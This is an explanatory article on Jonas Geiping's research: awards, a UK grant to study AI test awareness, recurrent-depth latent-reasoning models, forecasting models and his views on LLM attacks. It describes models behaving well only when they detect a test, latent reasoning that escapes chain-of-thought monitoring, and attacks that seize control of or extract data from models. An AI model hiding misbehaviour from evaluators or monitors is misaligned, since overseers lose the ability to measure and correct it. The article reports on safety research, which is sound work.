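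The association honoured Geiping for contributions to "Understanding of Safety, Security, and Efficiency in Modern Pattern Recognition", according to DAGM's *German Pattern Recognition Award*. The choice is unusual because most earlier winners worked on computer vision, such as reconstructing faces or interpreting traffic scenes, and no other citation since 2011 mentions safety or security. The citation covers a line of work, while the award that Geiping and his co-authors won at ICML in 2023 was for the watermark paper alone.

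Five of the competition's 19 winners since 2011 now belong to the Tübingen AI Center, including Brendel, who won in 2023. ZESS, a research centre at the University of Siegen, reported Geiping's award as the success of a former doctoral student and noted that he had been the student speaker of his doctoral programme.

### The Alignment Project grant

The largest funding commitment with published terms comes from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 10 February 2026 the institute announced that the department would fund Geiping, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko for two years. The grant pays for five full-time researchers, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). It is part of the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the department's AI Security Institute for research on making AI systems do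 what people intend.

Test awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real cases, recognizes 80 percent of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. In the remaining 20 percent of tests it misbehaves at its usual rate, so the testers measure 0.2 × 10 = 2 percent, a fifth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

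The team plans to publish several tools to address this problem. With probing, researchers look for signs in a model's internal activity that it is treating a situation as a test. With steering, they change that activity to see how the model behaves when it no longer treats the situation as a test. In the example, if steering worked completely and had no other effect, the measured rate would rise from 2 to 10 percent.

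The difficulty is with "nothing else", because steering might also confuse the model or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and so partly cause the higher rate itself. Researchers can help check for this with "model organisms", models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. If a model organism misbehaves in 10 percent of cases outside tests, the team can see whether steering produces the same rate or a higher one. This check is useful but not conclusive, because a trained-in flaw may work differently from one that arises by accident.

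The team also promises benchmarks and datasets, and intends to release everything as open source, which will let other researchers repeat the work. However, future models may be trained on the published tests and detect them more easily, so the benchmarks may need regular replacement. Abdelnabi's earlier work on measuring and steering test awareness was a "spotlight" at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, a distinction given to about the top 2 percent of submissions.

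The institute hasn't published the amount. Alignment Project grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. For five researchers over two years, the largest grant would provide £100,000 per researcher per year. The average grant, about £450,000, would provide £45,000, which is probably too little to cover a full-time researcher's salary and other employment costs. The Tübingen grant is therefore likely to be well above average.

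The programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects in its first round, fewer than 8 percent, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its £27 million comes from governments, charities and companies. Contributors include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, with OpenAI giving £5.6 million. The three companies have an interest in how their own models perform in safety tests. The institute names only the British government as the source of the Tübingen grant. Open publication should make it easier for outsiders to check the results.

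The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *News* lists no further award or new post for Geiping up to 20 November 2026, but it is incomplete and omits even the British grant. His colleagues Brendel and Andriushchenko each co-founded a company that year. Brendel's Ontic Labs works on AI for the physical world, and Andriushchenko's Exponential Security Labs develops defences for AI agents.

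## Research and stated views since 2023

After moving to Tübingen, Geiping kept working with Goldstein's group in Maryland. Their main joint project since then is a language model that can compute for longer before it produces each token. Most reasoning models spend extra computation by writing a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before they answer. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a model that instead repeats some of its layers and works only on its internal numbers. They call this latent reasoning.

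### The recurrent-depth model

The model has three parts. The prelude P turns the input text x into internal numbers e. The recurrent block R updates a second set of numbers, the state s, as many times as the user wants. The coda C turns the last state into probabilities p for the next token:

$$e=P(x),\qquad s_i=R(e,\,s_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

The starting state s₀ is random noise, and r is the number of repeats. The block receives e at every repeat, for a reason shown by the denoising example from Geiping's thesis, where the measured value was 3 and the right answer was 2. Gradient descent can reach that answer by repeatedly taking a quarter of the current guess and adding half of the measured value. This gives 4, 2.5 and 2.125 when starting from 10, and 1.5, 1.875 and 1.97 when starting from 0. Without the measured value, the rule would only divide by four,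 and every guess would shrink toward 0 whatever the picture was.

The team drew a new number of repeats for each training step, averaging about 32, because a block always trained with 32 repeats might work only with that number. Most draws were lower and a few were much higher, so the coda had to work with states from both short and long runs. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight repeats.

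The model has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers: two in the prelude, four in the recurrent block and two in the coda. When the recurrent block repeats 32 times, the computation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The team trained the model on 795 billion tokens of public data, with a large share of code and mathematics. Training took 21 sessions of up to 12 hours on up to 4,096 GPUs of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, whereas *Cramming* used a single GPU.

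The computing time allowed only one full run, and it took three attempts to start it successfully. In the first, the internal states of all tokens became identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state it received, so 32 repeats did no better than one. Changing the normalization layers and lowering the learning rate solved the problem.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. ARC-Challenge has hard multiple-choice science questions, where guessing scores 25. SciQ has easier questions of the same kind, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The "twin" is a model with the same layers, but the team trained it with a single pass through the middle block.

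| Model | Training tokens | Repeats | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 180 billion | 1 | 27.0 | 73.2 | 2.2 |
| Recurrent | 180 billion | 1 | 23.7 | 54.1 | 0.2 |
| Recurrent | 180 billion | 32 | 29.2 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
| Recurrent | 795 billion | 1 | 24.1 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent | 795 billion | 32 | 38.2 | 93.5 | 42.1 |

The rise from 0 to 42.1 on GSM8K overstates the method's benefit, because the model rarely ran with a single repeat in training. The twin is a better comparison. It scored 2.2 against the model's 10.2, but it also used far less computation, with 8 layers per token against 132. Latent reasoning was not the only source of the GSM8K scores, since the prompts contained eight worked solutions and the model could write out its own steps.

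Geiping and his co-authors estimate that training the recurrent model took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Multiplying 32 (billion parameters) by 0.8 (trillion tokens) gives about 26. The same calculation gives 28 for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, which scored 66.2 on GSM8K. So the recurrent model performs well for its parameter count, but it hasn't been shown to perform better than an ordinary model trained with the same computation. The comparison is imperfect because OLMo-2 had more carefully chosen data, and Geiping's team never lowered the learning rate at the end of training, although he had done so in *Cramming*.

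The number of repeats that helps depends on the task. On ARC-Challenge, scores levelled off after 8 to 12 repeats with no example questions, after about 20 with one, and after 32 with 25 to 50. Software can also stop the repeats once the predicted probabilities barely change. With this rule, the model used on average 3.5 more repeats on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, and its score on a conversation test hardly fell, from 5.63 to 5.56. Geiping and colleagues presented the work in the main track of NeurIPS in 2025.

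### Later looped models

A second paper, from November 2025, addressed the compute needed for training. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), including Geiping and Goldstein, converted pretrained models into recurrent ones. They used a model's early layers as the prelude and its later layers as the repeating block and the coda, and discarded the layers in between. They kept 16 of TinyLlama's 22 layers and about 73 percent of its parameters. They then trained the resulting model further, first on general text to repair the damage from removing layers, and gradually raised the average number of repeats.

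They estimated that a recurrent model that started from random numbers would need at least 950 billion training tokens to catch up with one built from Llama layers. The converted models also beat the originals on mathematics problems when given the same amount of further training computation. The models had about a billion parameters, and the paper doesn't establish that the conversion would be worthwhile for much larger ones.

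The strongest support for the general idea comes from a group that did not include Geiping. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and several universities trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Geiping's team used. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers up to four times, and a small added component learns when to stop early. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests.

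Zhu and colleagues also looked into the source of the gain and found that looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly 2 bits per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts. This fits an earlier result from Geiping's team, whose model scored only 38.2 percent on a science test from memory but 49.2 percent when the prompt included a relevant fact. Looping seems to help a model use the facts available to it, but it can't supply missing ones.

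Repeats also take time and memory. McLeish and colleagues list constant memory use as an advantage of recurrence, but *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores intermediate results separately for every repeat, so memory use grows with the number of repeats. Each repeat also has to wait for the previous one to finish. Geiping's team had found that overwriting old results partly solves the memory problem, though it doesn't shorten the wait. With room for only four repeats, their model scored 5.86 on the conversation test, no worse than with full storage.

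Other researchers have taken up both lines of work in 2026. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) treats the conversion method of McLeish and colleagues as its closest precedent. By October, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) had cited more than a dozen papers from that year, most of them on looped models, including work on machine translation and reinforcement learning. Looped models are an active research topic, but the number of papers is little evidence of whether companies will adopt the design.

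### Whether anyone can read latent reasoning

A written chain of thought helps with safety because a person or a second program can read it and may notice, for example, that a model plans to cheat on a test. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) explains that ordinary models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks because their architecture limits how much they can do internally. Recurrent depth loosens that limit. Korbak considers a move to models that reason in latent space "probably most worrying", because they "will no longer be monitorable".

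Geiping and his co-authors don't directly answer this objection in their 2025 paper. They promote the property that worries Korbak, which is that the model can capture reasoning "not easily represented in words", such as spatial thinking. They describe latent reasoning as an addition to written reasoning. Their model still produces ordinary text and can write out its steps, but a reader of that text would see a smaller part of the computation.

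To study the model's internal reasoning, Geiping and his coauthors plotted how the state of each token moves from one repeat to the next. Many states settle at a fixed point. Others circle, such as the state for "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, and some drift steadily in one direction, which the model might use to count repeats. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. When the paper came out, Geiping (2025) asked online whether "this model really is rotating shapes in a high-dimensional space". In March he compared internal and verbalized reasoning, using human thought as an analogy, on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Scaling Up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning with Jonas Geiping* (2025).

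These plots show that the computation has structure. Unlike a chain of thought, a circle doesn't reveal to a monitor what the model is about to do.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, recovered actual steps, but from a different kind of model. They studied Coconut and CODI, two methods that train a model on written solutions and replace the written steps with internal vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers removed the latent reasoning.

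The vectors did matter on arithmetic problems. In one problem, someone spent 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the model had to find the total time. Translated into the nearest words and numbers, the vectors contained the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in the vectors in 65 to 93 percent of the cases where a model answered correctly. As a control, they also looked for solutions to other problems, which appeared in at most 8 percent.

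They also tried to read the vectors without knowing the solution. Their method guesses a step, changes one number in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes as it should. For the smaller Coconut model, this produced a solution for 93 percent of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to succeed, and for 67 percent when all three did. The success rate was much lower for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points. This is a problem for monitoring, since the cases that most need an explanation are the hardest to read.

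It is also unclear how much of this applies to Geiping's model. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during their main training, and Geiping's model is one of those. There is little direct evidence on it. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour student-style project for the training organization BlueDot Impact, found that the model's internal steps were "sometimes interpretable" and that it gradually improved its answer.

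Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro gave fewer harmful responses on a standard test as the number of repeats rose, even beyond the number used in training. This is good news about Ouro's behaviour, but it doesn't address Korbak's concern about noticing a problem when the final answer looks harmless.

### Forecasting world events

Geiping's group also works with models that reason in words, including on questions about future events. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel, Ameya Prabhu, Moritz Hardt and Geiping trained a small model to forecast such events. Prabhu, Hardt and Geiping jointly supervised the work.

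Earlier work mostly used questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions are too few for large-scale training, and most have yes-or-no answers. A model that guesses is right half the time, so training often rewards bad reasoning. Chandak and colleagues wanted questions with many possible answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

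The researchers generated the questions automatically from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article. A second model rejected unclear questions, chose the best, and rewrote any that gave away the answer. Over 40 percent of the selected questions had contained the answer word for word. This process left 52,183 of about 745,000 questions.

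Training on questions that still contained leaks made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which the team had only removed the leaks.

Leaks can also come from search engines, which may return articles updated after the event. Geiping and Goel had warned about this earlier in 2025 in a paper with Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr. The forecasting team therefore used a fixed news archive and gave the model only passages published at least a month before the answer was due. Even so, the passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percent across the models the team tested.

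Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and the better attempts count more. The model had to give an answer and a probability q that it was right. A correct answer received a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one received −q². This rule, a version of the Brier score, gives the highest average reward when q matches the model's actual chance of being right. On hard questions, however, it barely rewards a best guess over no answer. If the model's best guess is right one time in ten and it states q = 0.1, its average reward is 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero gives a reward of 0, which is almost as good, and a model trained this way did so about 40 percent of the time.

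To solve this, the team added one point for every correct answer. The guess in the example is then worth 0.11, and the model still scores best on average by stating its confidence honestly, because the extra point doesn't depend on q. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. Rewarding correct answers alone made the model so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had always stated a probability of zero.

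The team built the finished model, OpenForecaster8B, from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They also added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to the training data, since training on open-ended questions alone hadn't helped with that type. They tested the model on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets they hadn't used for training. It beat GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size, on the Brier score. It was more accurate than the still larger Qwen3-235B but less accurate than some other models. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, it had the best accuracy of the models compared.

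These test sets are small enough that chance alone can move an accuracy score by about 5 percentage points in either direction with 302 questions, and by about 10 with 86. The paper describes the larger models it compares against as proprietary, although anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. All the larger models date from 2025 or earlier, and the main comparisons leave out human forecasters, so the results are better evidence for the training method than for the model's current rank among forecasters. The method also worked on other models, and raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points.

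After the forecasting training, the model's stated confidence also matched its accuracy better on general tests of facts and science, which the training had not included. A chatbot with this ability could say it doesn't know the answer when its confidence is low.

### Views on attacks, risk and openness

Geiping's clearest public position on security dates from February 2024, when public discussion of attacks on language models centred on "jailbreaks", which get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues argued that this focus was much too narrow. An attacker may also want to mislead a user, take control of the model, make a service unusable, or extract private data. They traced many of these weaknesses to training on computer code and to "glitch" tokens, odd entries in a model's vocabulary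 that they think developers should remove.

The argument matters most for systems that can act, for example by sending emails or spending money, because a successful attack on them has consequences before anyone reads anything. If a model can only write text, a person can still ignore the bad text an attack produces. In April 2024, on TWIML AI's *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything with Jonas Geiping* (2024), Geiping stressed the risk of deploying agents that can act and discussed how hard it still is to make neural networks robust.

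In May 2024 Geiping and 24 co-authors, led by Xiangyu Qi, published *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Safety research usually deals with the harm a system might do, and security research with what an attacker might do to the system. According to the abstract on Geiping's research page, the two fields developed separately and disagree on what "safety" and "security" mean. The paper proposes a common framework and argues that risk managers should consider both.

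Geiping's own work shows why both matter, since ordinary safety tests would miss the poisoned luggage scanner in *Witches' Brew*. But because the paper has so many authors, it is a weaker guide to his personal views than *Coercing LLMs*. He has since co-written *Strategic Dishonesty*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper on how dishonest answers from language models can make safety evaluations less reliable.

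Geiping has repeatedly discussed trust and openness in interviews. An episode of the Cyber Valley podcast, part of a series on the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's principal investigators, covers what trustworthy AI means, why it is hard to make a system both safe and efficient, and how universities and companies should share research. On TWIML in 2024, he discussed open models as a basis for security research. In November 2025, he talked about safety, interpretability and open models in Europe on The Information Bottleneck, in the episode *Recurrent-Depth Models and Latent Reasoning with Jonas Geiping*.

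In line with this view, he and his co-authors released the recurrent-depth model with its training data, code and intermediate versions, and the forecasting team published its model, code and questions. Because the recurrent model is public, outsiders such as the BlueDot participant could examine its internal states without asking for access. Attackers have the same access, which is a small concern for a research model of this size but a larger one for more capable systems.
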